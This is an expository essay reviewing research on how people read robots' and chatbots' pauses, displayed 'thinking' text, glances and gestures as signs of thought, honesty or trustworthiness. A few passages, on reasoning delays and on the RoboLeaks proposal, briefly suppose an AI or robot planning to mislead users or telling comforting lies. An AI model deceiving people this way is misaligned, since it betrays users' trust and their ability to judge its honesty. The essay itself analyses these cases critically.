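Alice's pause before "No worries, it's all good" was probably long for human conversation, where the gap between turns is typically about 200 milliseconds. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* explains that people can only respond this quickly by predicting what the other person is about to say and planning a reply in advance. A robot that waits for silence before sending a transcript to its language model starts preparing its reply only when a person would already be speaking.

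Emma Templeton and colleagues had 66 people each hold ten conversations with different strangers, and found that people felt more connected when they responded to each other faster, according to Dartmouth's *When two people are on the same page in a conversation*. This alone does not show that replying faster makes people feel more connected, since people who like each other may reply faster. But listeners also perceive more connection between two speakers when an experimenter has shortened the gaps in a recording than when the same recording has longer gaps.

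People have some basis for taking another person's slow reply as a sign of inattention. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, participants whom coders rated as better listeners replied faster, but the relationship was weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect relationship). One slow reply is therefore weak evidence of whether someone was listening, even between people.

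### Delay on the line

Telephone and video links can delay a reply without either speaker having hesitated. Suppose that a link adds d seconds in each direction, and that Ben starts to answer g seconds after he hears Ana finish. Ana hears his answer after

g + 2d

seconds. If Ben replies in 0.2 seconds and the link adds 0.6 seconds each way, Ana waits 1.4 seconds, while Ben has every reason to think he answered promptly.

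In *Why are you so slow?*, Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014) added delays to calls between three people and then to calls between two strangers. Callers did not rate the connection quality any lower with delays of up to 1.2 seconds, but they judged the people at the other end to be less attentive, less extraverted and less conscientious. According to an article about this research in The Conversation, a delay of 1.2 seconds also made people seem less friendly.

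Delay also changes what happens in a conversation, so the callers were judging more than silence. If Ana hears nothing for a second, she may start to speak again just as Ben's answer reaches her, and Ben will seem to have interrupted. To Ben, it seems that Ana interrupted him. Each has noticed a real overlap or late reply but has the wrong explanation for it.

Callers don't blame the line for a pure delay because, as Schoenenberg and colleagues point out, it has no sound of its own. When a delay comes with an echo, people hear their own voice return and recognise a technical fault. They then rate the quality much lower. In one earlier experiment with a delay of 600 milliseconds each way, the echo lowered ratings by about one point on the usual scale. People who know each other well may also recognise the fault, because they know how fast the other person normally reacts. Someone who meets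 a robot for the first time hears no echo and doesn't know how fast the robot normally reacts.

*The Fragility of Intergroup Relations* (Pearson, West and colleagues, 2008) tested a delay that participants were not meant to notice consciously. The researchers paired 144 White, Black and Latino students who were strangers. Each pair discussed the Iraq war or the 2004 US presidential election for six minutes from separate rooms, over closed-circuit television. For some pairs, digital video recorders delayed both sound and picture by one second. Nobody mentioned a delay or seemed to suspect one afterwards.

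When a White student talked to a Black or Latino student, the delay made participants more anxious. They also perceived their partners as more anxious and were less interested in talking to them again. When both students came from the same group, the delay made participants perceive their partners as less anxious, although Pearson and colleagues had predicted it would make no difference. They explain the result for mixed pairs by arguing that people expect such conversations to be tense, and a slow reply is ambiguous enough to seem to confirm this.

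The size of these effects is uncertain because the experiment split only 29 mixed pairs between two conditions, and several results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The theory also does not explain why the delay seemed to relax people in same-group pairs. Still, the experiment is evidence that a pause has no single fixed meaning, since the same one-second delay from the same equipment shifted people's judgements in opposite directions.

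### Slow answers and suspicion

*Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence on delay and honesty, from fourteen experiments with 7,565 people in the US, Britain and France. In one, 1,133 people listened to short recordings in which someone was asked whether they had liked a friend's cake or had stolen money from their employer. The speaker answered "Yes, I did" to the first question or "No, I didn't" to the second. Ziano and Wang used the same recording each time and inserted silences of different lengths before the answer, so differences in the voice could not affect how honest the speaker seemed.

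A one-second silence before an answer made almost no difference to how sincere people rated it. After two seconds, they rated the answer 0.41 points less sincere on a seven-point scale than an immediate one, and after five seconds, 0.83 points less. Ten seconds lowered the rating hardly any more than five.

In a second experiment, 562 people watched videos of a police interrogation in which an actor playing the suspect denied stealing a few thousand dollars. Viewers judged the suspect guilty 40% of the time when the denial came immediately and 73% of the time when it came after about five seconds.

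#### What listeners think happens during the pause

Ziano and Wang argue that people assume a speaker who pauses is holding back a true thought and making up a false one. In one experiment, a woman called Michelle said she liked the film she was watching with a friend. Readers thought it more likely that she was suppressing another thought if she had waited two seconds (3.67 out of seven) than if she had answered at once (2.83). In another, a three-second wait made readers more likely to think she had invented her answer on the spot.

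To check that these beliefs affect judgements of sincerity, Ziano and Wang left out the delay and told some readers that Michelle "seems to be suppressing another thought". Her sincerity rating fell from 4.97 to 3.31. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because suppressing a thought while answering is close to what "insincere" means. Better evidence comes from changing the delay alone, which changed what people believed about Michelle's thoughts.

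The effect of a delay also depends on the answer. In another scenario, readers imagined that their best friend tasted a cake they had made and gave an opinion, either immediately or after 15 seconds. The delay lowered the friend's sincerity rating by 1.17 points if the opinion was "really good", but by only 0.43 if it was "really bad", presumably because people see little reason for anyone to invent a harsh opinion. Ameca's two-second wait came before praise for its creator, the kind of answer that a delay harms more.

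#### When the pause has an excuse

A delay does less harm if there is an innocent explanation for it. Ziano and Wang told 800 people about John, who denied an accusation either immediately or after about ten seconds. The accusation was minor or serious, and concerned either that day or ten years earlier:

| Accusation | Sincerity, immediate denial | Sincerity, denial after 10 seconds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
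| Stole candy today | 4.65 | 3.03 | 1.62 |
| Stole candy ten years ago | 4.07 | 3.61 | 0.46 |
| Murdered a man today | 4.55 | 3.51 | 1.04 |
| Murdered a man ten years ago | 4.48 | 3.65 | 0.83 |

The drop was statistically significant in every case except the old candy theft. This makes sense, because an honest person might need ten seconds to remember whether they stole candy a decade ago, but nobody should need that long to remember whether they committed a murder. However, the test for this pattern only just reached significance (p = 0.048), so the pattern deserves less confidence than the basic effect of delay.

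In another version of the interrogation experiment, Ziano and Wang told half the viewers to ignore how quickly the suspect replied. This instruction reduced the gap in guilty judgments between fast and slow suspects by a little under half. Without it, viewers judged the fast suspects guilty 31% of the time and the slow ones 75%. With it, the figures were 35% and 60%. (The 35% comes from the paper's results table; the text gives 41%, apparently because of a misprint.) Viewers given the instruction admitted that they had still considered speed to some extent.

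#### Whether the suspicion is justified

Ziano and Wang cite a good deal of research in which people were slower when they lied than when they told the truth. The usual explanation is that a liar has to keep the truth in mind, hold it back and construct an alternative. People therefore have some reason to suspect slow answers from each other, but in these experiments the delays could not indicate lying because the experimenters chose them.

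The explanation does not carry over easily to a language model. A model that answers without reasoning first does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text whether the sentence is true or false, so a false "No, I didn't" takes no longer than a true one. A model that reasons first could take longer over a lie if it worked out how to deceive someone, but it could also take longer over an honest answer to a hard question, and the person waiting could not tell the two apart.

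The speakers in Ziano and Wang's studies were all people, most gave very short answers, and participants only heard, watched or read about them. Observers might be more forgiving of a robot because they know machines have technical limits, or stricter because they expect computers to be fast. Experiments in which participants themselves wait for a machine show some of both reactions.

### Waiting for a machine

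A faster response from a robot is not always better. Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond?*, found that people liked a robot best when it took one second to respond, and advised designers to keep the response within two seconds. Even one second is several times as long as the usual gap between turns in human conversation, so users seem to accept longer delays from robots than from people.

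With text-only assistants, people can read a much longer wait as a good sign. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in the US a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. Participants used it to write things, such as a slogan, or to get advice, such as how to help a coworker who could not concentrate at home. Each participant had the same delay before every answer began, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

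The waits were artificial, because the software requested each answer straight away and then held the text until the assigned time was up. Participants nevertheless rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The difference in usefulness between 2 and 20 seconds was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports one. The wait had no significant effect on trust.

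Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing. This was a misreading, because a timer set the delay. In the 20-second condition, the model had probably finished writing many of the answers long before anyone saw them.

The misreading was mild, though. Ratings of thoughtfulness differed by about a third of a point, and 63 of the 140 people said the delay made little or no difference to them. A few found it frustrating. Tan and colleagues also had to exclude 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended, which may have made the randomly assigned groups slightly less comparable.

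#### Visible thinking

While the user waits, many chatbots now display text that describes what they are "thinking". In some systems this text is the model's reasoning or a summary of it. In others it is closer to a statement of good intentions. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such statements in *Watching AI Think*.

In one study, 234 people told a chatbot about a bad habit and about a situation that had upset them. Some participants saw a panel with a "thinking" message for five seconds before the advice appeared. One kind of message stressed empathy, for example that the chatbot aimed to provide "a safe and supportive environment". Another stressed expertise and evidence. The remaining participants saw no panel.

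GPT-4o wrote both the message and the advice, but in response to separate prompts. The prompt for the message asked for a statement of the chatbot's "values and intentions", and the prompt for the advice was the same in every condition. The message that participants saw displayed as thinking was therefore not a record of how the model had arrived at the advice. Cox and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. They had tried GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model that can reason before it answers, but decided it was too slow for a flowing conversation.

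On a 100-point scale of emotional responsiveness, the chatbot scored 49 with the empathetic messages, 39 with the expert ones and 35 with none. The empathetic messages also made it seem warmer than no message did (4.7 against 4.0 out of seven), and the expert ones raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. One participant felt supported because the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully", while another was "irritated because it took too long".

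People who saw no message panel also skipped the five-second wait, so some of the difference between them and people who saw a message could come from the wait rather than the words. Both kinds of message lasted five seconds, so the ten-point difference in emotional responsiveness between them came from what people read while they waited. That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

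#### Fillers

A robot or avatar can also say "hmm" or "well...", or make a gesture, to show that a reply is coming. Shiwa and colleagues found that a spoken filler made people's impression of a slow robot less negative. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports a similar result for free-form conversations with avatars that ran on a language model. Longer delays worsened people's view of the avatars, and fillers made the response time seem better when the delay was 4 or 6.5 seconds.

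Results conflict on how fillers affect other qualities. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which vocal fillers gave a robot more social presence (the feeling of being with someone) and fillers that suited the context made an agent seem more competent. But in another experiment, voice assistants that used fillers seemed less intelligent. Gestures did better than spoken fillers in one comparison, which fits the scores Arora and colleagues found for their avatar Alex.

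One possible reason for the conflict is that "um" shows users that the system has heard them and has not crashed, but from a person it also suggests difficulty in finding words, and listeners may assume the same of the machine. Tokkio chooses its acknowledgement words at random, so only the first inference would be sound.

### Care or failure

A wait of five seconds made suspects look guilty in Ziano and Wang's videos, and a wait of the same length, with a message on the screen, made a chatbot seem considerate to some of Cox and colleagues' participants. The most plausible explanation is that people compare the wait with the time they think an honest and competent speaker would need:

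unexplained delay = actual delay − expected delay

A suspect who did not steal the money should need no time to say so, so a five-second pause before the denial needs explaining. A question about how to handle a painful argument with a partner might well take five seconds or more to answer, and an instant reply could seem careless. On this account, people have no general preference for fast or slow answers, and a wait becomes suspicious or worrying only when it is longer than the question seems to need.

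John's old candy theft fits the formula well. So does earlier research that Ziano and Wang describe, in which taking longer made people think better of a difficult decision and worse of an easy one. But the formula is still a hypothesis. Ziano and Wang suggest testing whether a nine-second delay would look insincere to people who expected a four-second one, but they did not run that experiment. Pearson and colleagues' same-group pairs, who seemed calmer to each other with a delay, do not obviously fit the formula.

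Expectations also depend on what someone has used before. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) had 202 people use a text chatbot that replied either instantly or after a delay. The delay increased the sense of human contact for people who had never used a chatbot but reduced it for those who had. The novices could compare it only with human chat partners, whereas the others knew that a chatbot could answer at once. Lufthansa had slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it replied unnaturally fast. There are surely fewer novices now than at the time of the study, so a delay added for realism is probably less likely to help than it was.

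How people react to a delay also depends on what the system is for. In its review of earlier work, *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* notes that people generally want customer service to be quick, while a moderate delay may make a virtual companion seem more human. It also suggests that older adults may prefer a slower pace. A single response delay would therefore suit some of a robot's users and annoy others.

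People tend to attribute very long waits to a fault rather than to thought. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 14% of those who noticed a delay blamed a poor connection or some other technical problem, and this explanation was most common after the longest waits. These people were closer to the truth than those who inferred deliberation, even if they named the wrong fault. Such a fault is easy to imagine in a chat window because most people have seen a web page stall. Robots show fewer signs of a technical problem, particularly when software keeps their faces and eyes moving during the wait.

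The experiments don't settle how people would judge a robot that paused before answering an accusation. Ziano and Wang's results suggest that people would become suspicious, but the studies of chatbots suggest that people might think the robot was considering its answer carefully.

### Where the seconds go

Several processes add to the response delay of a talking robot or avatar, and only some of them have anything to do with the question:

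| Part of the delay | What makes it longer | Does it reflect the model's work on the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of a turn | A speaker who trails off or sounds unfinished | No |
| Recognising speech | Slow hardware or software | No |
| Network | Congestion, or data arriving out of order | No |
| Queue at the server | Many users at the same time | No |
| Reading the prompt | A long conversation or added documents | Partly |
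| Writing before speech can start | Hidden reasoning, or a long first sentence | Yes |
| Producing speech and movement | Waiting until sound and face are ready | No |
| Deliberate delay | A designer's choice | No |

The network row includes delays that don't come from a weak signal. According to The Conversation, internet calls split speech into small packets that can take different routes, and the receiving software has to put them back in order. If a packet is late, the software can drop it or make the listener wait for it. A robot whose language model runs in a distant data centre depends on similar traffic in both directions.

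The share of the delay caused by each component varies greatly between systems. In NVIDIA's sample log, the language model accounted for almost none of the delay, whereas working out what to say and do accounted for more than half of it in the humanoid robot Sophia. A person facing either system would perceive only a pause, sometimes followed by a facial expression delayed for the same reasons.

Reasoning can make the model's share much larger. Let n be the number of small pieces of text that a model writes before the first one that the robot can speak, r the number it writes per second, and c the sum of all the other delays. Then the response delay is

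D = c + n / r

Tan and colleagues displayed text at 25 pieces per second. At that speed, writing 100 pieces of reasoning, well under a page, would delay a model's answer by four seconds. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but a model can write thousands of pieces before it answers a hard question.

Some delay therefore comes from the model's computation, and an observer who thinks "it is working on my question" can be right for the right reason. Timing can in principle carry information that the model's words do not, unlike Tokkio's face, which can reveal nothing about the model beyond what those words contain. Even if a developer removes the reasoning from the transcript, the time it took still lengthens the pause.

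How much it carries depends on how steady everything else is. If c and n / r vary independently, the share of the variation in delay that comes from the model's writing is

Var(n / r) / (Var(n / r) + Var(c))

If the writing time typically varies by one second from one question to the next, and the other delays vary by two seconds, the writing time accounts for 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in the total delay. Most of the differences that a user notices then have nothing to do with the model. If a steadier connection reduced the variation in the other delays to half a second, the share would be 80%. A designer can also remove the information altogether by holding every answer until a fixed time, as Tan and colleagues did.

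Even a delay caused entirely by reasoning shows only that the model wrote more text before it spoke. That text might be an arithmetic check or a plan to mislead the user, and both would take the same time if they were equally long.

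## A guessing game in which robots glanced at the answer

A glance at an object seems to reveal more than a pause does, because people tend to look at what they have in mind, while a pause can accompany almost any thought. A child who has hidden a toy behind the sofa, for example, may keep looking at the sofa. Psychologists use the term *nonverbal leakage* for behaviour that reveals a state the person did not mean to show.

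A robot with scripted eyes cannot leak anything in this sense, because a designer planned every movement. In *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (2009), Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues tested whether people would use a robot's glance anyway. A hidden operator, not a language model, listened to the participants and chose the robots' replies from a library of recordings.

### Two glances and 14 objects

The researchers first filmed two pairs of men playing a guessing game with 14 everyday objects on a table. One player secretly picked an object, and the other asked yes-or-no questions until he identified it. Pickers often glanced very briefly at their object just before answering, apparently trying to check the answer without being noticed. The researchers then had robots copy this glance, although four players are too few to establish how people in general behave.

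Two robots then played the picker. Geminoid is an android that looks very much like a man, while Robovie has a stylised, obviously mechanical face. Each of 26 Japanese students played eight rounds with one of the robots. In four rounds, the robot looked at the object it had picked for 400 milliseconds before answering two of the first three questions. In the other four, it paused for the same time without glancing, so the students couldn't use the delay as a clue. Nobody told the students to watch the robot's eyes.

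The students needed fewer questions (p = 0.04) and less time (p = 0.02) in the rounds with glances. The glance was a decoupled signal, but it was not misleading, because the choice of object determined both where the robot looked and which answers were true. Students therefore had good reason to guess the object the robot looked at, though any who thought the robot had given it away by accident were mistaken.

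When the researchers asked what cues the students had used, significantly fewer reported the glance from Geminoid than from Robovie. (The paper's discussion reverses this finding once, but its results and conclusion agree.) Students who reported the glance did no better than those who did not. Mutlu and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to such cues automatically, but with 26 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

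### Whether the lifelike robot was easier to read

The researchers predicted that the glance would help with Geminoid but not with Robovie, and they report finding this. The time saved was just significant for Geminoid (p = 0.05) and not significant for Robovie. These two results do not establish that the robots differed, because a nonsignificant effect can be almost as large as a significant one.

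The paper's test statistics (F = 3.93 for Geminoid and 1.75 for Robovie) allow a rough check. Their square roots, 1.98 and 1.32, express each saving in standard errors, the typical size of the error due to chance. If both savings had the same standard error, the gap between them would be

(1.98 − 1.32) / √2 ≈ 0.47

standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time, so the experiment says very little about which robot's glance was more useful.

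Mutlu and colleagues did report a direct comparison of this kind for pet owners, who made up half of the sample. The glance helped them significantly more than it helped the other students. The researchers suggest that living with an animal makes people more sensitive to nonverbal behaviour, but neither of their two hypotheses concerned pets and the study had only 26 participants, so this unexpected result needs to be replicated.

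Several students said they had seen Robovie's glances but had not thought them intentional. They were right that the robot did not intend the glances, but this belief may have led them to ignore a useful clue.

### Attention or mind-reading

Mutlu and colleagues conclude from the faster guesses that students attributed intentions to the robots. A simpler explanation is that the glance drew the students' eyes to the right object, which then came to mind sooner. The questionnaires could not be used to tell these explanations apart, because every student had played rounds of both kinds before filling them in.

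Robot gaze can shift attention even when it carries no information. In *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Friebe, Samporová and colleagues, 2023), 42 people pressed a key as soon as one of two lamps changed colour. Just before the change, a small humanoid robot called iCub, either in the room or on a monitor, looked at one of the lamps. It looked at the correct lamp in half of the 80 trials, and the researchers had told participants that it might move randomly. People still responded faster when the robot had looked at the correct lamp (288 milliseconds) than when it had looked at the other (298 milliseconds).

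A ten-millisecond effect is far too small to matter in a guessing game, but it suggests that people follow a glance without first deciding whether it is worth following. The effect may depend on the robot meeting the person's eyes beforehand, as iCub did. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) notes that robot gaze directs attention less reliably than human gaze, and cites evidence that robot gaze directs attention only after eye contact.

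### How accurately people read a robot's gaze

A glance is useful only if the observer can tell where it landed. In a follow-up, Mutlu and colleagues asked 12 people which of the 14 objects Robovie, Geminoid or a human had just glanced at:

| Who glanced | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Robovie | 31.9% |
| Geminoid | 39.6% |
| A human | 37.5% |
| Chance | 7.1% |

The differences between the three were not statistically significant. People did several times better than chance, but they were wrong more than 60% of the time, even when judging a human's gaze. In the game, a rough idea of the direction could still help. If the robot had already said its object was red, only four objects remained, and a glance to the left might rule out two or three of them.

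Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, measured errors in distance instead. A humanoid called NICO turned its head towards a spot on a touchscreen, moved its arm towards the spot but stopped early, or did both, and 28 people touched the place they thought it was aiming for. Their guesses were more accurate with the head alone than with an arm that stopped 60% of the way to the target, but less accurate than with an arm that stopped at 80%. People were most accurate with both cues and fastest with the head alone. In other trials the head and arm aimed at slightly different spots, but the paper does not report how people resolved the conflict.

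People can also perceive a gaze when nothing has moved. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026) proposes giving robots two hollow eye sockets, shaped so that they seem to follow the viewer around the room. The robot needs no camera, motor or gaze software for this, because the illusion comes entirely from the viewer's visual system.

### If the glance had nothing to do with the answer

The glance helped because the experimenters tied it to the true answer. A separate gaze program that has no information about the coming reply might pick targets at random to make the figure seem alive, or turn its gaze to whatever is brightest or moving.

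A simplified version of the game shows what would happen to someone who kept trusting the eyes. Suppose a guesser normally needs N questions. Now the robot glances at an object before the first question, and the guesser always begins by asking about the object it seemed to look at. If p is the probability that this object is the answer, and a wrong guess leaves the guesser roughly where they started, the average number of questions is

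1 + (1 − p) × N

Mutlu and colleagues designed their game to take about five questions, so N is 5:

| What the robot looks at | p | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| No glance | – | 5.0 |
| The answer, with Geminoid's eyes | 39.6% | 4.0 |
| The answer, with Robovie's eyes | 31.9% | 4.4 |
| A random object | 7.1% | 5.6 |
| The most conspicuous object | 7.1% | 5.6 |

The same habit saves a question in one case and wastes more than half a question in another. It helps only when p is above 1/N, which is 20% here. With the random program, even a guesser who identified every target would find the answer only one time in 14, so sharper eyesight would not help.

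The last row assumes that the robot is equally likely to have picked any object. If it tended to pick conspicuous objects, a program that directed its gaze at them would be right more often, but the guesser could do just as well by looking for conspicuous objects on the table. Over several rounds, a guesser might notice that the robot always looks at the same red teapot and start to ignore the glance. Someone who meets the robot only once can't notice this and may conclude that it is thinking about the teapot.

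Partly random gaze is an established technique. Mutlu (2011), in *Designing Embodied Cues for Dialogue with Robots*, describes an experiment in which Honda's humanoid ASIMO told a fable to two listeners at a time. Its gaze model combined rules with chance, and the experimenters directed 80% of its glances to one listener and 20% to the other. Among the eight women, those who received more glances remembered more of the story but rated the robot less favourably. The 12 men showed neither effect. With so few people, the difference between the sexes may be due to chance, but the women seem to have reacted to a proportion that the experimenters had set.

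### When the eyes contradict the words

A talking robot with separate gaze software sometimes names one thing while looking at another. Staudte and Crocker (2011) deliberately created this mismatch in *Investigating joint attention mechanisms through spoken human–robot interaction*. People watched videos of a robot, little more than a moving camera on a stand, making statements such as "The cylinder is taller than the pyramid that is pink." A brown pyramid also stood on the table. The robot's gaze predicted which object it would name only about 55% of the time.

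In the first experiment, participants judged whether each statement was true. They took about a third of a second longer to confirm a true statement when the robot looked at the wrong pyramid than when it looked at the right one. They followed the robot's gaze throughout the experiment, even though it misled them almost as often as it helped.

The second experiment did more to separate attention from mind-reading. The researchers asked 36 people to correct the robot aloud, without time pressure, whenever it made a mistake. In some trials, the robot made a true statement but looked at the wrong pyramid. Participants "corrected" the statement to describe that pyramid in 14.6% of these trials, or 21 times, compared with four times when the gaze matched the words and once when the robot looked at neither pyramid.

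Staudte and Crocker argue that a shift of attention alone cannot explain which object people chose, and that participants took the robot's gaze to show what it meant to talk about. They also think that people who corrected true statements had probably never looked at the pyramid the robot named. If so, these people missed the pyramid because their attention was elsewhere, then corrected the statement because of what they believed the robot intended. If a language model had written the robot's sentences while another program pointed the camera, the camera's direction would have led listeners to replace the model's correct words with a claim it had not written.

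An easier task gave a more reassuring result. In *Speech and Gaze Conflicts in Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions*, Admoni, Datsikas and Scassellati (2014) had a small snowman-shaped robot ask 22 people to pick objects, for example "the cube in the green zone". In a third of the trials, the robot looked at a different object from the one it named. People picked the named object 99.7% of the time. A matching look made them about a quarter of a second faster than no look, and a wrong look did not slow them down. Admoni and colleagues suggest that picking an object leaves people enough mental capacity to recover from a wrong look, whereas Staudte and Crocker's participants also had to compare sizes.

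Even so, when Admoni and colleagues asked whether anything had seemed unusual, six of the 22 participants wrote about the robot misdirecting them on purpose. They misread the robot, which followed a fixed script and had no goal of fooling anyone. When a human actor gave the same looks, five of nine people wrote such comments, including "She tried to trick me with her gaze." The groups are too small to show that people suspect humans more readily. However, *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025) found that people were more likely to interpret an avatar's ambiguous gaze as a request for help if they believed a human rather than an AI controlled it.

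Eyes that disagree with the body can also look dishonest. Yang and Sejima (2024), in *A Robot Behavior Design on Modulated Intention Indication in Social Robots*, had a small robot announce that it liked one of two sets of cards and drive towards that set. When its eyes turned to the other set as it drove, participants' estimates of which set it wanted shifted, and they rated the robot less honest and more as if it were hiding something. Turning the whole head had no significant effect. One participant thought the robot turned its head to recognise the cards with its camera, but its image recognition was switched off. The statistics overstate the evidence because Yang and Sejima treated 100 questionnaires from 25 people as independent.

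People can learn to distrust a robot's eyes if they have something more reliable to watch. Pupil Labs' *Can Robots Communicate Intention with a Simple Glance?* summarises two experiments by Lara Naendrup-Poell and Linda Onnasch, in which participants predicted where an industrial robot with cartoon eyes on a screen would move its arm. When the eyes indicated the wrong target for a short period, people trusted the robot less and looked less at the screen and more at the arm. Their trust recovered gradually once the eyes were accurate again. Pupil Labs sells the eye-tracking glasses that the researchers used, but the second experiment repeated the first and got the same results. Participants could see from the arm within moments whether the eyes had been right, whereas people usually have no such check on what a talking robot intends.

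### Robots designed to give themselves away

In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose building leakage, or seemingly involuntary signs of lying, into robots that deceive people to help them, such as a rescue robot that plays down an injury to keep someone calm. The researchers hope these signs would make the robots more human-like and more transparent. They outline a test in which a robot plays a problem-solving game with students, but have not yet reported results.

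Human signs of lying are a poor model for such a robot. Esposito and colleagues cite a review in which only a higher-pitched voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable, and they acknowledge that many findings about other cues are hard to replicate. A designer could make a robot's sign perfectly reliable by triggering it with every lie, just as Mutlu and colleagues triggered the glance with the answer. But the comforting lie fails if the injured person recognises the sign, and the robot is no more transparent if they don't.

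The robot's lies also have to be marked as lies in the software, which is simple when a designer writes them in advance. If a language model misled someone without marking its words as false, the sign would not appear, and a person who had learned to rely on it would take the robot's steady gaze as evidence of honesty.

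## Nexi, a robot distrusted for its gestures

People trusted Nexi, a humanoid robot from the MIT Media Lab, less because of gestures that had nothing to do with how it would behave. Mutlu and colleagues' robots, by contrast, glanced at the right answer, so people who followed their eyes did well. A team led by the psychologist David DeSteno of Northeastern University published two experiments in 2012. The first looked for signs of selfishness in people, and Nexi reproduced those signs in the second.

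### The token game

Both experiments used the Give-Some Game. Two players start with four tokens each. A token is worth $1 to a player who keeps it, but $2 to the other player if it changes hands. Neither knows what the other has decided. A player who gives g tokens and receives r tokens earns, in dollars,

(4 − g) + 2r

The extreme cases look like this:

| | Partner keeps all four | Partner gives all four |
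|---|---|---|
| You keep all four | You $4, partner $4 | You $12, partner $0 |
| You give all four | You $0, partner $12 | You $8, partner $8 |

Each token given away costs the giver a dollar whatever the partner does, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. But two players who keep all their tokens earn half as much as two who give them all away. Players also guess how many tokens they will receive, so researchers can check how accurately they judged each other.

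A small gift is hard to interpret, because a player may give little out of selfishness or because they expect little in return. DeSteno's team treated the number of tokens given as a sign of how trustworthy the giver was. *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust* (Lee, Knox and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up by members of the same team, treated it as a sign of how much the giver trusted the partner.

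### Four gestures in human conversations

In the first experiment, 86 students formed 43 pairs of strangers who talked for five minutes, either across a table or by instant message. They learned about the game only afterwards, so they had no reason to deceive each other while they talked, as Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* points out. Both groups were about equally generous, but people who had met face to face predicted their partner's gift about 37% more accurately. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

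Even so, they may not have been good judges. Lee and colleagues pooled face-to-face conversations between 112 people, some of them from this experiment, and found that participants' guesses were wrong by 1.00 token on average. Guessing two tokens every time would have been wrong by only 0.83. Participants were too pessimistic on average, expecting 2.28 tokens when their partners gave 2.58.

To find out which behaviours predicted selfish play, coders watched videos of the face-to-face pairs and counted 12, including smiles, nods and looks away. Four of them predicted it when taken together: touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away. No single behaviour was a useful predictor ("There's no one golden-cue," DeSteno says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Who (and What) Can You Trust?*). People who did these four things more often gave fewer tokens,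 and so did their partners.

The relationship was modest. People made an average of about 11 of these gestures in five minutes, and the team estimated that every four additional gestures were associated with giving 0.15 fewer tokens. Someone who made twice the average number would therefore be expected to give about 0.4 fewer tokens.

The link between the four gestures and the tokens may also have been a coincidence. The team chose the gestures partly by checking how each behaviour related to the tokens in the same data, and partly from earlier knowledge of which gestures suggest unease. Of the 495 possible sets of four behaviours from the 12, about 25 would be expected to pass the usual 5% test even if none of the behaviours meant anything. The team did not test every set, and described the experiment as exploratory.

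### Two operators and one body

The researchers used a robot rather than an actor to make the gestures. According to MIT Media Lab's *Human-Robot Trust*, people constantly make movements they are unaware of, and even trained actors cannot reliably perform one gesture while keeping everything else the same. With a robot, the researchers could choose exactly which gestures each participant saw.

In the second experiment, a Wizard-of-Oz study, 64 people from the Boston area each talked to Nexi for ten minutes about set topics, such as what they liked about the city. One woman voiced the robot in every conversation, using scripted answers, while software copied her head movements onto it and matched its mouth to her speech. A different experimenter moved the arms and torso by clicking buttons. A face-tracking program kept Nexi's eyes on the participant, and its eyebrows rose when the speaker's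 voice got louder. Participants did not know about the operators. Northeastern University's *Trusty robot helps us understand human social cues* explains that they assumed they were playing the token game with the robot.

For 31 participants, Nexi performed each of the four gestures one to three times, replacing some of its ordinary conversational gestures. The other 33 saw only ordinary gestures. The woman who spoke for Nexi did not know which group a participant was in, so she could not have adjusted her tone to match. The experiment deliberately separated Nexi's movements from its words, which a person supplied, as a language model does in a system like Tokkio.

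### Less trust, but no less liking

People who saw the four gestures rated Nexi as less trustworthy. Those who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. But people who saw the gestures liked Nexi as much as the others did, so the lower trust did not come from a general dislike of the robot.

The team's path diagram, which estimates the strength of each step, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The gestures raised perceived untrustworthiness by about 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point went with nearly 0.2 fewer tokens. The reduction in giving that ran through distrust was therefore about

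0.74 × 0.19 ≈ 0.14 tokens

or one token for every seven participants. This is a rough figure. The diagram omits the minus signs on the unstandardised coefficients for this second step, and an experiment with 64 people cannot estimate them precisely. The gestures had no significant effect on tokens apart from the one through distrust, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

The evidence for the two steps also differs. The researchers assigned the gestures at random, so the difference in ratings must be due to either the gestures or chance. Distrust was only correlated with giving fewer tokens, and someone who had already decided to keep their tokens might have rated Nexi as untrustworthy to justify keeping them. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between trust in the robot and tokens given to it, so trust accounted for about 7% of the variation in giving.

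Some of the lower trust may instead have come from missing gestures. Nexi's four gestures replaced ordinary ones, so the participants who saw them also saw fewer of the movements that normally accompany friendly talk.

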